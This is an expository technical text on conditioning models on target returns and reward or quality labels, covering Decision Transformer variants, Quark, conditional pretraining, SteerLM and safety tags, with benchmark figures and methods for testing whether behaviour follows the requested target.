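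Decision Transformer may also benefit from poorer trajectories on the walking robots. When Omori and colleagues trained it on only the top 10% of trajectories, its average score fell from 75.4 to 72.9. Bhargava and colleagues added data gradually, starting with the best trajectories, and found that Decision Transformer never got worse as poorer ones were added. Cloning peaked with the best 20–40% and then declined sharply.

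The return label lets a builder train on poor trajectories as well as good ones, without choosing a cut-off between them. Chen and colleagues count this as an advantage because finding the best cut-off for cloning requires trials in the real environment. Choosing a target return usually requires such trials too, but changing the target, unlike changing the cut-off, doesn't require retraining. A model that clones only the best trajectories also can't be set to perform moderately, so it wouldn't suit uses such as the adjustable video-game opponent.

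All this assumes that the network learns to use the return label, which it may not. Emmons and colleagues compared methods on a task where a four-legged robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal in a maze. Averaged over six datasets, cloning the successful runs scored 41.4, Decision Transformer 19.8 and cloning everything 16.7. In the medium and large mazes, cloning the successful runs scored between 28 and 42, while Decision Transformer never scored above 1. Decision Transformer did worse even though its return labels contain the same information used to select the successful runs.

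On the kitchen robot tasks, Emmons and colleagues' return-conditioned model averaged 1.0, while plain behavior cloning, which uses no return label, averaged 51.5. The team requested a score of 110 on a scale that ends at 100, which may partly explain the model's low score.

### How much the transformer matters

That return-conditioned model was a feedforward network with two hidden layers that received only the present state and the average reward per step the user wanted from then on. It averaged 71.7 on the nine walking datasets, three points below Decision Transformer, and 25.6 in the mazes, six points above it. The transformer appears to add little when the state fully describes the situation.

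The information the model conditions on mattered more. When Emmons and colleagues gave the same kind of network a goal to reach instead of a return, its average score rose from 25.6 to 53.5 in the mazes and from 1.0 to 54.0 in the kitchen. A location in a maze gives the network much more information about which way to turn than a return of 1 does. The drawback is that someone has to know what the reward is for, and a walking robot rewarded for speed has no obvious goal state.

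The best networks were also generally larger than those researchers normally use for imitation or standard reinforcement learning. Emmons and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a conditioned model has to represent poor behaviour as well as good.

History made a large difference on Atari, and it mattered more than the return on all four games. On Pong, the model scored 2.5 with the return but only one step of context, and 85.2 with the history but no return. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history helps the model identify which of the many policies in the data was playing. If so, the history could also work against the requested return. After the model plays badly, its input contains evidence that a weak player is playing, and the training data would favour continuing to play badly, whatever return the user asked for.

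### Choosing the target

Someone has to choose the numerical return to condition on, whereas a user with a success token can just ask for success. There are several ways to choose the number.

Chen and colleagues mostly set the target for the walking robots to a fixed expert return, such as 3,600 for Hopper. This target is easy to understand, and the user can check afterwards whether the model reached it. However, the user must know what an expert scores, and the method works best if the data contain runs at that level. For HalfCheetah, whose datasets had relatively low returns, they found that half the expert return worked better. Emmons and colleagues tuned the target separately for each task and describe choosing one without any trials as an open problem.

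Other users set targets above the maximum return. On Qbert and Seaquest, Chen and colleagues requested about five times the best return in the data. Wang and colleagues say that targets above the theoretical maximum are usual, and their own targets for Hopper and HalfCheetah are double those used in 2021. With such a high target, the user needs only a rough idea of what return is possible, and the remaining target cannot reach zero early. If a user asks for 20 points and the model scores them halfway through a game, the remaining target is 0, which amounts to a request to stop scoring. But targets above the maximum lie outside the training data, and Wang and colleagues warn that a target can be too high as well as too low.

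Lee and colleagues avoid picking a number by having the model **sample a return, with a tilt towards expert play**. They reorder the sequence so that the return comes after the observation, and train the model to predict it. At each step the program draws a target from

$$P(R_t \mid \text{expert}, h_t) \propto P_\theta(R_t \mid h_t)\, \exp\left(\kappa\, \frac{R_t - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

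where $h_t$ is the history up to and including the present observation, $P_\theta$ is the model's own prediction, $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the ends of the range of returns, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the tilt. The model then chooses an action for that target.

Lee and colleagues used a $\kappa$ of 10 and returns from −20 to 100, so every extra 30 points multiplies a return's weight by about 12. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1% to returns of 20, 50 and 80. After this weighting, the program selects them as the target return 40%, 53% and 7% of the time.

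With $\kappa$ at zero, this procedure is the same as behaviour cloning, because sampling a return in its natural proportion and then a matching action just reproduces the data. More generally, if the model's predictions are exact, the tilt changes the behaviour policy $\beta$ into

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s) \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[w(R) \mid s, a]}{\mathbb{E}[w(R) \mid s]}$$

where $w(R)$ is the exponential weight. This is the earlier formula for conditioning, with an average weight in place of the chance of one particular return. At the taxi junction, where the return is 1 or 0, the back street's share is 20% with no tilt, 30% with a $\kappa$ of 1 and 60% with a $\kappa$ of 10. A stronger tilt takes it no further, since 60% is what conditioning on success gives.

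With the tilt, nobody needs to know the best possible score. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) tests this on five text adventure games. With no tilt, the requested returns were typical and the model played accordingly. With a strong tilt, it did as well as a model given each game's maximum score. The requested return also adapts during a run, because the program draws a new one at every step. After a traffic jam, the taxi model would predict a longer drive and the new request would be achievable, whereas the subtraction loop would still require making up the lost minutes. However, the user can no longer specify an exact return and can only adjust the strength of the tilt.

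The tilt also depends on the model's return predictions, which can be wrong. Tatematsu and Wachi (2025), in *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, examined the model that Lee and colleagues released. All 41 games share one range of returns, but in some games no recorded player came near the top of that range. A trained network still gives such returns a small probability, which the exponential then magnifies. Tatematsu and Wachi found that in two games the program could set a target return between 60 and 100, although the data contained no returns in that range.

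They fix this by fitting the tilt to each game's data. They label the last 10% of each game's recorded episodes, which come from late in the player's training, as expert. They then replace the exponential with the share of episodes at each return that were expert, so a return that never occurred gets no weight. They also pull the model's predicted returns towards the frequencies in the data when the two disagree.

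Without retraining, the aggregate score over 39 games rose by 28%, from 1.35 to 1.73 times human level. Fitting the tilt alone raised it to 1.61. Scores improved by more than 10% on 14 games and fell by more than 10% on four, including Frostbite, which dropped from 0.50 to 0.19. The method also needs a way to identify expert episodes, and Tatematsu and Wachi acknowledge that some datasets may not contain any.

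## Training language models with reward tokens

A language model can condition on a quality label much as Decision Transformer conditions on a return. The prompt and the tokens so far are the state, and the next token is the action.

In a game, the return-to-go changes as points come in, but text is usually scored only when it is finished, so the label stays the same throughout. The builder gets the reward from a scorer, usually another trained model such as a toxicity classifier, rather than from a game or simulator. New data is easy to produce because the model can write more text at any time and the scorer can rate it. But testing the model with the same scorer shows only that the label controls the score.

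### Quark: sorting a model's own text

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used reward tokens to remove unwanted habits from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Their method repeats five steps:

1. The model writes continuations for a set of prompts.
2. A scorer rates each continuation, which then joins a pool with all the earlier ones.
3. A program ranks the whole pool by score and cuts it into equal buckets (five in most of the experiments), each with its own reward token.
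4. The model trains on texts from every bucket, with the matching token in its input.
5. The model writes new continuations under the best token, and the process returns to step 2.

For a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and a token $r_k$, training maximises

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x, r_k) - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x, r_k)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary next-word prediction with the token as an extra input. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes drift from the original model, $p_0$. It uses the KL divergence to measure how much the two models' probabilities differ at each word. Removing the penalty, which had a default weight of 0.05, left toxicity almost unchanged and made the text slightly less fluent.

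If the model fitted the first pool perfectly, under the best token it would write as GPT-2 does when its text scores in the top fifth. Most of the improvement came from repeating the process. When Lu and colleagues drew every sample from the original GPT-2, which amounts to a single round of conditioning, the trained model produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts on 18.3% of prompts. When they drew fresh samples from the model being trained, under the best token, the figure was 3.5%. Drawing those samples under randomly chosen tokens lost nearly all of this benefit.

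The main toxicity test used prompts known to elicit offensive text, and a second test used story-writing prompts that were not used in training. Google's toxicity classifier, Perspective, provided both the training reward and the test scores. The table also includes DExperts, an earlier method that adjusts word probabilities during generation, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the usual reinforcement learning method for language models. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a larger model, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

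| Model | At least one toxic text in 25, main test | Same, story prompts | Perplexity, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 15.6% | 32.4 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

Human raters saw less difference between the two best methods, Quark and PPO. In the main test, they judged each method's text less toxic than the other's in 12% of pairs. On the story prompts, Quark led 15% to 8%.

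In the sentiment test, Quark was trained to write positive text, and it raised the share of positive continuations after neutral prompts from 50% to 95%. After negative prompts, only 47% of its continuations were positive even with the best reward token, compared with 0% for GPT-2 and 43% for PPO. Training for negative text worked somewhat better, cutting the share of positive continuations after positive prompts from 99% to 28%.

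Quark was less effective at reducing repetition. On a diversity measure that runs from 0 to 1, a conventionally trained GPT-2 scored 0.04 and Quark scored 0.35. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of unwanted words, scored 0.61. Quark's label applies to a whole text and does not identify which word was the mistake. Combining the two methods raised the score to 0.67, and human raters preferred the combination to either method alone.

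The five toxicity tokens kept their order throughout training, with each better token producing less toxic text. Toxicity also fell over time under every token. One likely reason is that cleaner samples kept entering the pool, which moved the boundaries between buckets. A Quark token marks a rank within the current pool, so its meaning shifts as the pool improves.

Lu and colleagues also tried training on the best bucket alone. This cut toxicity further, but it raised perplexity from 12.7 to 21.9 and lowered a measure of variety in the wording from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect the model overfitted to a small set of texts. As with Decision Transformer, the poorer examples were worth keeping as long as they were labeled.

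### Labels from the start of pretraining

Quark starts with a model that has already learned undesirable behaviour. In *Pretraining language models with human preferences*, Korbak and colleagues instead tested labelling the text from the start of pretraining. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of text. They put a good or bad token before each line in the programming task and before each sentence in the other tasks, which worked much better than using one label per document.

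| Task | Scorer | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding offensive text | Detoxify, a trained classifier | A high estimated probability of toxicity |
| Avoiding personal information | Scrubadub, which combines pattern rules with a trained name recognizer | Names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details |
| Following Python's style guide | pycodestyle, a rule-based checker | Style violations |

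They compared this method, called conditional training, with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the same scores. Filtering discards the worst documents and repeats the rest until the training budget runs out. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability the model assigns to badly scored text. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression keep all the text but give higher-scoring segments more weight.

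Korbak and colleagues had each model write 4,096 short texts, with no prompt except the good token for the conditional model, and rated them with the scorers used in training. Average toxicity was 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for conditional training, about 13 times lower. Filtering came closest to conditional training overall and slightly beat it on code style. But on two of the three tasks, filtering moved the model's predictions away from a much stronger model's predictions more than any other method did, which the team treats as a sign of lost ability. The two weighting methods barely improved on ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood training worked well for toxicity but did little for the other tasks.

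Conditional training did little harm to scores on tests of general ability. The models matched or slightly beat ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, and came close on a set of language-understanding tasks. On programming, however, the conditional model did worse than the ordinarily pretrained one. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining there, and only when each model had 100 attempts at a problem.

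**Adding the labels later worked less well.** Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models that had seen 50% or 90% of the data and introduced the labels for the rest, so every model saw about the same amount of text. The final score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the second half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. Fine-tuning usually takes up far less than a tenth of training, so the result favours early labels, though only for very small models and supervised fine-tuning. They also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but left it out because they couldn't get competitive results.

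The adversarial test used another language model, InstructGPT, to write prompts meant to provoke bad text. Over ten rounds, it received the most successful prompts so far and wrote more like them. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional models' scores stayed up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models. For personal information, the attack took ten rounds to make a model with early labels score as badly as a model with late labels did after one. But scores were still getting worse after ten rounds, with no sign of levelling off. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method for toxicity and the least robust for personal information.

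### Several dials at once

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses seven labels instead of a single overall rating: quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness. Each label runs from 0 to 9 and appears in the input as plain text, such as "humor:9".

SteerLM first trained a model to predict human ratings of chatbot replies, then used it to label a larger collection, including about 349,000 conversations without human ratings. It then fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter language model to write each reply given the prompt and the labels. Finally, the language model wrote new replies under the highest quality setting, 9, the rating model scored them, and the language model trained on them with the scores they received. As in Quark, if the model writes a poor reply when asked for quality 9, it trains on that reply as an example of poor quality.

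The labels accounted for most of the improvement. With GPT-4 as judge, a model trained on the rated conversations without labels scored 79.7% as high as ChatGPT 3.5. Adding the human ratings as labels raised this to 96.2%, and the full SteerLM method reached 104.2%, of which the last round of sampling contributed only half a point. The unlabelled model was a weak baseline because it had learned from good and bad replies alike. Guanaco, a larger model that another team trained only on the top-rated replies from the same collection, reached 102.4%. GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, against 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5.

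Raising the toxicity dial made the text more toxic, but only slightly. On 100 provocative prompts, settings of 0, 3, 6 and 9 produced average Perspective scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104, on a scale of 0 to 1. Even at the maximum setting, the text was barely toxic on average. This may be because the training data had too few matching examples. If the other dials stayed at their usual settings, the request combined maximum toxicity with maximum quality and helpfulness, and few replies in the data would have earned all three.

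Dong and colleagues demonstrated the humour dial on two prompts. When asked for a joke, the model told one at a setting of 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. They suggest this could suit a formal chatbot. The example also shows that the humour dial can affect other qualities, because a model that can tell jokes but says it doesn't know any is less helpful and less truthful.

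They did not systematically measure whether changing the requested value of one attribute also changes the others, but the training data give reason to expect it. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) collected 37,000 replies, rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes, for use with the same method. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness, 0.63 with coherence, 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. Given these correlations and the spread of the ratings, a reply rated one point higher on helpfulness would typically be rated about 0.9 points higher on correctness and 0.2 points higher on verbosity. A model conditioned on helpfulness alone would reproduce that pattern, so a user who asked for more helpful answers would also get longer ones.

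Setting every reward token explicitly should prevent this, provided the training data contain the combination. Combinations that go against the usual correlations have fewer examples. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found a similar difficulty with written instructions instead of reward tokens. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to make a text harder to read and more formal, or easier to read and less formal, its average error was 0.404. The error rose to 0.535 when the two changes went against the usual correlation, as in harder to read but less formal.

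Later work found other weaknesses in SteerLM. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original training never directly checks whether the model's replies have the requested attributes. The paper's revised method, SteerLM 2.0, samples several replies to each request and trains the model towards those that match the request better. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity. The reimplementation differed from the original in several ways, so SteerLM itself may not be the cause.

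### Safety tags in pretraining

Since 2025, researchers have tried labels on pretraining data at much larger scale. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on a 600-billion-token dataset. They inserted a tag at 5% of the positions in each harmful passage and nowhere else. During generation, a search procedure called SafeBeam uses the model's own predictions of the tag to avoid harmful text, so the user never supplies the tag. SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations, drops the half after which the tag is most likely to come next, and chooses among the rest in the usual way.

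The tag was one of several changes to the data. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. Each row from the third onwards keeps the changes from the row above and adds to them.

| Pretraining data | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
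| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Plus harmful text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus educational material about ethics | 20.0% |
| Plus harmfulness tags and SafeBeam | about 8% |

The tags and the search together account for 12 points of the 31-point difference between the first and last rows. Training on only the safest text made the model more compliant with harmful requests, whereas Korbak and colleagues found filtering to be one of the better methods. They mostly measured what a model wrote unprompted, while this test measured how a chatbot handled harmful requests. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

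They also tried adding the tag only during later instruction training, which left compliance at about 30%, and concluded that the tag has to be present from the start. However, they say the model in that comparison had standard pretraining. If it also lacked the rewritten text and refusals, their absence would explain part of the gap.

In the same setup, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared introducing the tags and rewritten data at the beginning of training, after 20% of it and after 60%. Before the starting point, the models trained only on safe text. With SafeBeam, which uses the tag at run time, models that had the tags from the beginning were the safest. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% usually gave better results, both before and after instruction training. Starting earlier also meant more tagged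 text in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

### Quality labels in pretraining

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used labels to make models more capable. The team includes a lead author of *Quark*, and its method is similar to *Quark*'s but simpler. A language model rated each document for style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and condensed the ratings into one of five labels from "low" to "high". The team then put the label in front of the document as ordinary text. Each figure in the table is an average over several benchmarks, and the fine-tuning rows use a different set of benchmarks from the first two rows.

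| Stage of training | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 7.5 billion parameters | 43.1 | 48.7 |
| Continued from an early checkpoint | 46.8 | 53.1 |
| Fine-tuning, general data | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuning, heavily filtered data | 49.2 | 50.0 |
| Fine-tuning, third dataset | 43.7 | 45.4 |

These benchmarks have right answers, so the gains can't come from a quirk of the scorer, as they might in the toxicity tests. The model trained from scratch gained most in mathematics and programming, the only subjects with labelled documents. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 35.8 to 50.2. A model trained with labels but tested without one did about as well as an ordinary model, as the theory predicts, since a return-conditioned model with no return specified falls back on behaviour cloning. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in fine-tuning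 to the data, which had already been selected for quality, leaving less for the labels to distinguish.

In continued training, labelling every document instead of just the mathematics and programming ones left the overall average almost the same but raised the GSM8K score from 41.2 to 68.5. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because the training data included GSM8K's practice problems. If so, the high label may have come to mean partly "text like GSM8K", which would confuse quality with source.

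The team also continued training a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens. Labels had mixed effects on two programming benchmarks. The model scored 70.0 on HumanEval with labels, 10.3 points higher than without them, but labels lowered its MBPP score from 60.0 to 55.3. On GSM8K, the model had scored 92.1 before the extra training, and its score fell to 87.5 with labels and 78.3 without them.

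Replacing the five labels with a written critique of one or two sentences raised the continued-training average from 53.1 to 55.7. Part of this gain may come from better prompting, since adding the same kind of critique to an ordinary model's prompt raised its score from 46.8 to 49.6.

### When the text contradicts the label

Quark's negative prompts and Korbak and colleagues' adversarial ones both set the text against the label. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why the text often has so much influence. Without a label, a language model has to infer what kind of text it is continuing:

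$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}) = \sum_k P(k \mid \text{text so far}) \times P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}, k)$$

Here $k$ is a feature such as the text's source or tone, and the sum runs over its possible values. Whoever writes the preceding text can shift the model's estimate of $k$. A label that states $k$ directly removes the need to estimate it, but if the label is just another token in the text, later text can still outweigh it.

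Mancelle-3B receives the labels through a separate network that the text cannot alter. Each of its 844 labels covers a group of related features in the upcoming passage, and a user can ask for a feature to be present or absent. The features come from the internal activity of another language model. The training data also included passages spliced together from different documents, so that the earlier text was a poor guide to what came next and the labels were more useful for predicting it.

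For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, to follow either written instructions or a SteerLM-style list of labels. Each model had to include a given concept in its answers while an attacker added text designed to remove that concept. One attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and the other used another language model to propose and refine the added text.

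| Method | Concept score kept under refined prompts | Concepts removed by the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, separate channel | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Pythia, written instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, SteerLM-style labels | 73% | 11 of 33 |

The SteerLM-style model learned its labels only in fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much of Mancelle's advantage comes from the separate channel and how much from learning the labels earlier. The concepts also mostly concerned content, which may be easier to preserve than quality. Without an attacker, the model with written instructions expressed the requested concepts more strongly than Mancelle did.

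The protection covers only the text input, so an attacker who can write directly into Mancelle's internal layers can remove most of the steering. Labelling also takes a lot of computing. Castillo and colleagues kept it to between 5% and 10% of their computing budget by repeating a small dataset for nearly ten passes, and they blame this repetition for Mancelle's slightly lower scores than Pythia's on general benchmarks. They estimate that labelling enough text to train in a single pass would take about half as much computing as pretraining.

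## Testing whether behaviour follows the request

To test whether the target affects a model's behaviour, a tester has to change the target, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the behaviour changes. A high score under a high target doesn't show that the target had any effect, because a model that plays well whatever the target would score the same.

### Sweeping a numerical target

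The usual test for numerical targets is a sweep. The tester chooses target returns across the range that matters, runs many episodes (complete attempts at the task) at each one, and compares the average return with the target. The tester can score ordering by counting how often the higher of two neighbouring targets produced the higher average. The mean absolute error is the average distance between achieved and requested returns. The slope of a straight line fitted to the results shows how much the achieved return rises for each extra point requested. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0 means the request has no effect.

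Suppose the taxi firm sweeps three models from 40-minute drives down to 20-minute ones:

| Requested return | Weak response | Constant delay | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | −31 | −46 | −30 |
| −35 | −29 | −41 | −30 |
| −30 | −28 | −36 | −30 |
| −25 | −26 | −31 | −30 |
| −20 | −25 | −26 | −30 |
| Neighbouring pairs in order | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Mean absolute error | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
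| Slope | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |

The second and third models have the same error. A user can correct the second by always asking for a drive six minutes faster, but nothing will correct the third. The first model has the smallest error, and its requested and achieved returns have a correlation of 0.99, yet changing the request by 20 minutes changes the drive by only six minutes. The correlation can still be high because it measures how closely the points follow a line, even when that line is almost flat.

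The error of a model that ignores the request (6.0 here) is worth calculating for every sweep, because without it a reader can't tell whether an error of 5 is good.

The tester also has to say whether the error is measured on the average or on single episodes. If half the drives take 15 minutes and half take 25, the average matches a request for 20, but every drive misses it by five minutes.

The number of episodes needed depends on how much their results vary. If drive times at a given target have a standard deviation of six minutes, the average of 30 drives has a standard error of 1.1 minutes, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.5 minutes. Neighbouring averages for the first model are only one or two minutes apart, so a test with 30 drives per target could easily rank them in the wrong order. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half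 a minute would take nearly 300 drives per target. More episodes don't reduce variation between training runs, so the tester also needs to train the model several times.

### Testing two tokens

With a high and a low reward token there is no slope to fit, and the main result is the high-low gap. The taxi model at the station junction should catch 40% of trains under the high token and 15% under the low one. Suppose a test of 100 drives under each token gives exactly those results. The gap is 25 points, and its standard error is

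$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + \frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{100}} \approx 0.061$$

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 13 to 37 points. The test shows that the token affects behaviour, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 565 drives under each token.

A tester who can repeat exactly the same tasks under both tokens, as in a simulator, needs fewer attempts. Suppose the model solves 40 of 100 tasks under the high token and 15 under the low one, and 12 of those 15 are among the 40. Only 31 tasks have different outcomes, and the interval around the 25-point difference shrinks to between 15 and 35 points. The tester also needs a third set of attempts, by a model trained without labels, as a baseline.

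### Why two sweeps of HalfCheetah disagree

In 2021, Chen and colleagues varied the target return given to Decision Transformer on four Atari games and the three walking and running robots. Requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost exactly on Pong, HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot) and Walker. On Seaquest, the model could follow requests for returns above the best in its training data, though it played poorly. The team presented the results as graphs and did not report an error or a slope.

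Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about HalfCheetah. When they varied the requested return for Decision Transformer and several of its descendants, the HalfCheetah models hardly responded.

A third set of tests helps to reconcile the two. Tanaka and colleagues tested Decision Transformer on the same three kinds of HalfCheetah data as Yang and Zhang, but with different targets:

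| Sweep of Decision Transformer on HalfCheetah | Targets | Error, medium-replay data | Error, medium-expert data | Error, medium data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and colleagues | 7, between the bottom and top 5% of returns in each dataset | 7.2 | 17.0 | 36.9 |
| Yang and Zhang | About 125, from −280 to 12,135 for every dataset | 30.9 | 19.8 | 29.2 |

The two rows use different scales and error measures. Tanaka and colleagues set their lowest target to 0 and their highest to 100, and report the mean absolute error. Yang and Zhang use the benchmark's own scale, where 100 is expert level, and report the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses.

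On the medium data, both teams found that the request had little useful effect. A model that ignored the request and always scored 50 would have an error of 28.6 across the seven evenly spaced targets, which is lower than Decision Transformer's 36.9. A single mediocre policy produced the whole dataset, so most of its returns are close together and the model trains on few examples of other returns. Tanaka and colleagues blame this lopsided distribution for the poor results.

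Chen and colleagues used the medium-replay data, which covers a wide range of returns. The error of 7.2 on that dataset supports their claim of a close match. Yang and Zhang's error of 30.9 does not necessarily contradict that claim, because their targets go up to expert level and Decision Transformer's best score on this data is only 36.6. Nearly two thirds of the targets were higher than any score it had achieved.

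The next table compares the measured error with the errors two hypothetical models would make on targets spread evenly from 0 to 100. One gets Decision Transformer's best score whatever the request. The other meets every request exactly up to that score, and gets that same score when asked for more.

| HalfCheetah data | Best score | Error if it ignored the request | Error if it followed the request up to its best score | Measured error |
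|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | 36.6 | 31.8 | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| Medium | 42.6 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| Medium-expert | 86.8 | 46.8 | 2.8 | 19.8 |

On the medium-replay data, a model that ignored the request and one that matched every request within its reach would differ in error by less than three points, so the measured error is weak evidence of which one the tested model resembles more. On the medium data, the measured error is close to that of a model that ignores the request. On the medium-expert data, the model clearly responds to the request, but not accurately.

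The choice of dataset and the range of targets therefore explain most of the conflict. Differences between versions of the model probably don't, since both later teams used the official Decision Transformer code. But the dataset and targets don't explain everything. On Pong, Chen and colleagues saw an almost exact match, while Tanaka and colleagues, using targets from within the data, measured an average error of 20.4 on their 100-point scale.

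### Making the return harder to ignore

Tanaka and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention, the mechanism by which each position in a transformer collects information from the others. The attention weights must add up to one, so more weight on states leaves less for returns and actions. In a Decision Transformer trained to control a four-legged robot, the first layer gave most of the weight to states and very little to returns. When they ran the model, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero at every target, which means the robot kept collecting reward at the same rate after it had met the request.

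Their Return-Aligned Decision Transformer (RADT) takes the returns out of the main sequence and brings them back in two ways. First, each state and action attends to a separate sequence containing only returns, so all of that attention has to go to returns. The model then adds the result to the state or action. Second, the return at each step produces a set of multipliers $\gamma$ and offsets $\beta$ that adjust the state or action from the same step:

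$$s' = (1 + \gamma) \times \text{normalized}(s) + \beta$$

RADT reduced the average error on the robot data by 44.6% overall. The error fell from 12.7 to 3.4 on medium-replay, from 17.3 to 8.9 on medium-expert and from 28.5 to 20.0 on medium. On Atari the reduction was 65.5%, but much of that came from Qbert, where Decision Transformer's average error was 184. That error is larger than the whole range of targets, which suggests that Decision Transformer usually scored far more than the user asked for. Across the other three games, the error fell by about half.

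On the robots, the step-by-step adjustment reduced RADT's error more than the separate attention did. On the medium-replay data, RADT's error was 15% to 50% of Decision Transformer's, depending on the robot. Removing the separate attention raised that range to 19% to 59%, while removing the step-by-step adjustment raised it to 32% to 93%. In one timing test, RADT took 28% longer to train.

The new architecture barely reduced the error on HalfCheetah's medium data, from 36.9 to 36.3. Giving the return more influence can't make up for a shortage of examples at other returns.

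RADT also did much worse in Yang and Zhang's wider sweep. Its average error over nine datasets was 18.6, against 21.4 for Decision Transformer, but on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data its error was 50.2, against 30.9. If it had got its best score, 41.3, at every target, its error there would have been about 30. It must therefore have scored far below 41.3 at some targets, most likely those above any return in the data. Following the requested return more closely also makes a model more likely to perform badly when that return is poorly chosen.

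### Keeping the return out of the sequence

A simpler design drops the old returns. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that these are redundant. In the four-leg taxi drive, the first three returns-to-go were −23, −17 and −13. Once the model has the −13, the other two add only that the first leg took six minutes and the second took four. If the states and actions already describe where the taxi is and what the traffic is like, these past rewards can't help the model choose the next turning.

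Decoupled DT's transformer reads only states and actions. Just before the model predicts an action, the latest return scales and shifts the transformer's output, much as in RADT's step-by-step adjustment. The average score on the nine walking and running datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6. Much of the gain came from Hopper, a one-legged robot, whose score on the medium data rose from 68.3 to 99.4. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the score rose only from 42.5 to 43.0.

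Hiding the old returns from an ordinary Decision Transformer left its score on Hopper's medium dataset at 69.1, so their redundancy alone can't have been the problem. How the latest return enters the model seems to matter more.

The redundancy argument also has exceptions. The same team's later model, SlimDT, uses essentially the same design for the walking robots, but Wang and colleagues found that this way of adding the return failed on tasks with a simulated hand. In those tasks, the reward can jump after a tiny change in the state, and they think the history of returns helps the model detect these jumps. They therefore let the states interact with the whole sequence of returns before the transformer reads them. Removing returns from the transformer's sequence still reduces the computation needed for attention to about four ninths of the original amount.

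Neither paper reports results across a range of target returns. Both show higher scores at one high target per robot, which a model could achieve by performing better regardless of the target. The best evidence that this design improves control comes from RADT, where the step-by-step adjustment alone considerably reduced the error between target and actual returns.

### Penalizing a response in the wrong direction

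Yang and Zhang changed the training objective as well as the architecture. Their model, Q-ALIGN DT, uses a second network to estimate the value $Q(s, a)$ of an action, meaning the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. During training, a program adds a random amount $\delta$ to every return in the model's input and checks how the chosen action changes. If $a$ is the action under the original request and $a^\delta$ the action under the altered one, the penalty is

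$$L_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} |Q(s, a^\delta) - Q(s, a)| & \text{if the value moved in the opposite direction to the request} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the taxi model picks a turning with an estimated value of −27 when asked for a return of −25, and one with an estimated value of −29 when asked for −20. The penalty is 2, because the higher request led to an action with an estimated value 2 lower. If the second turning had an estimated value of −26, the penalty would be zero, even though the request rose by five and the value by only one.

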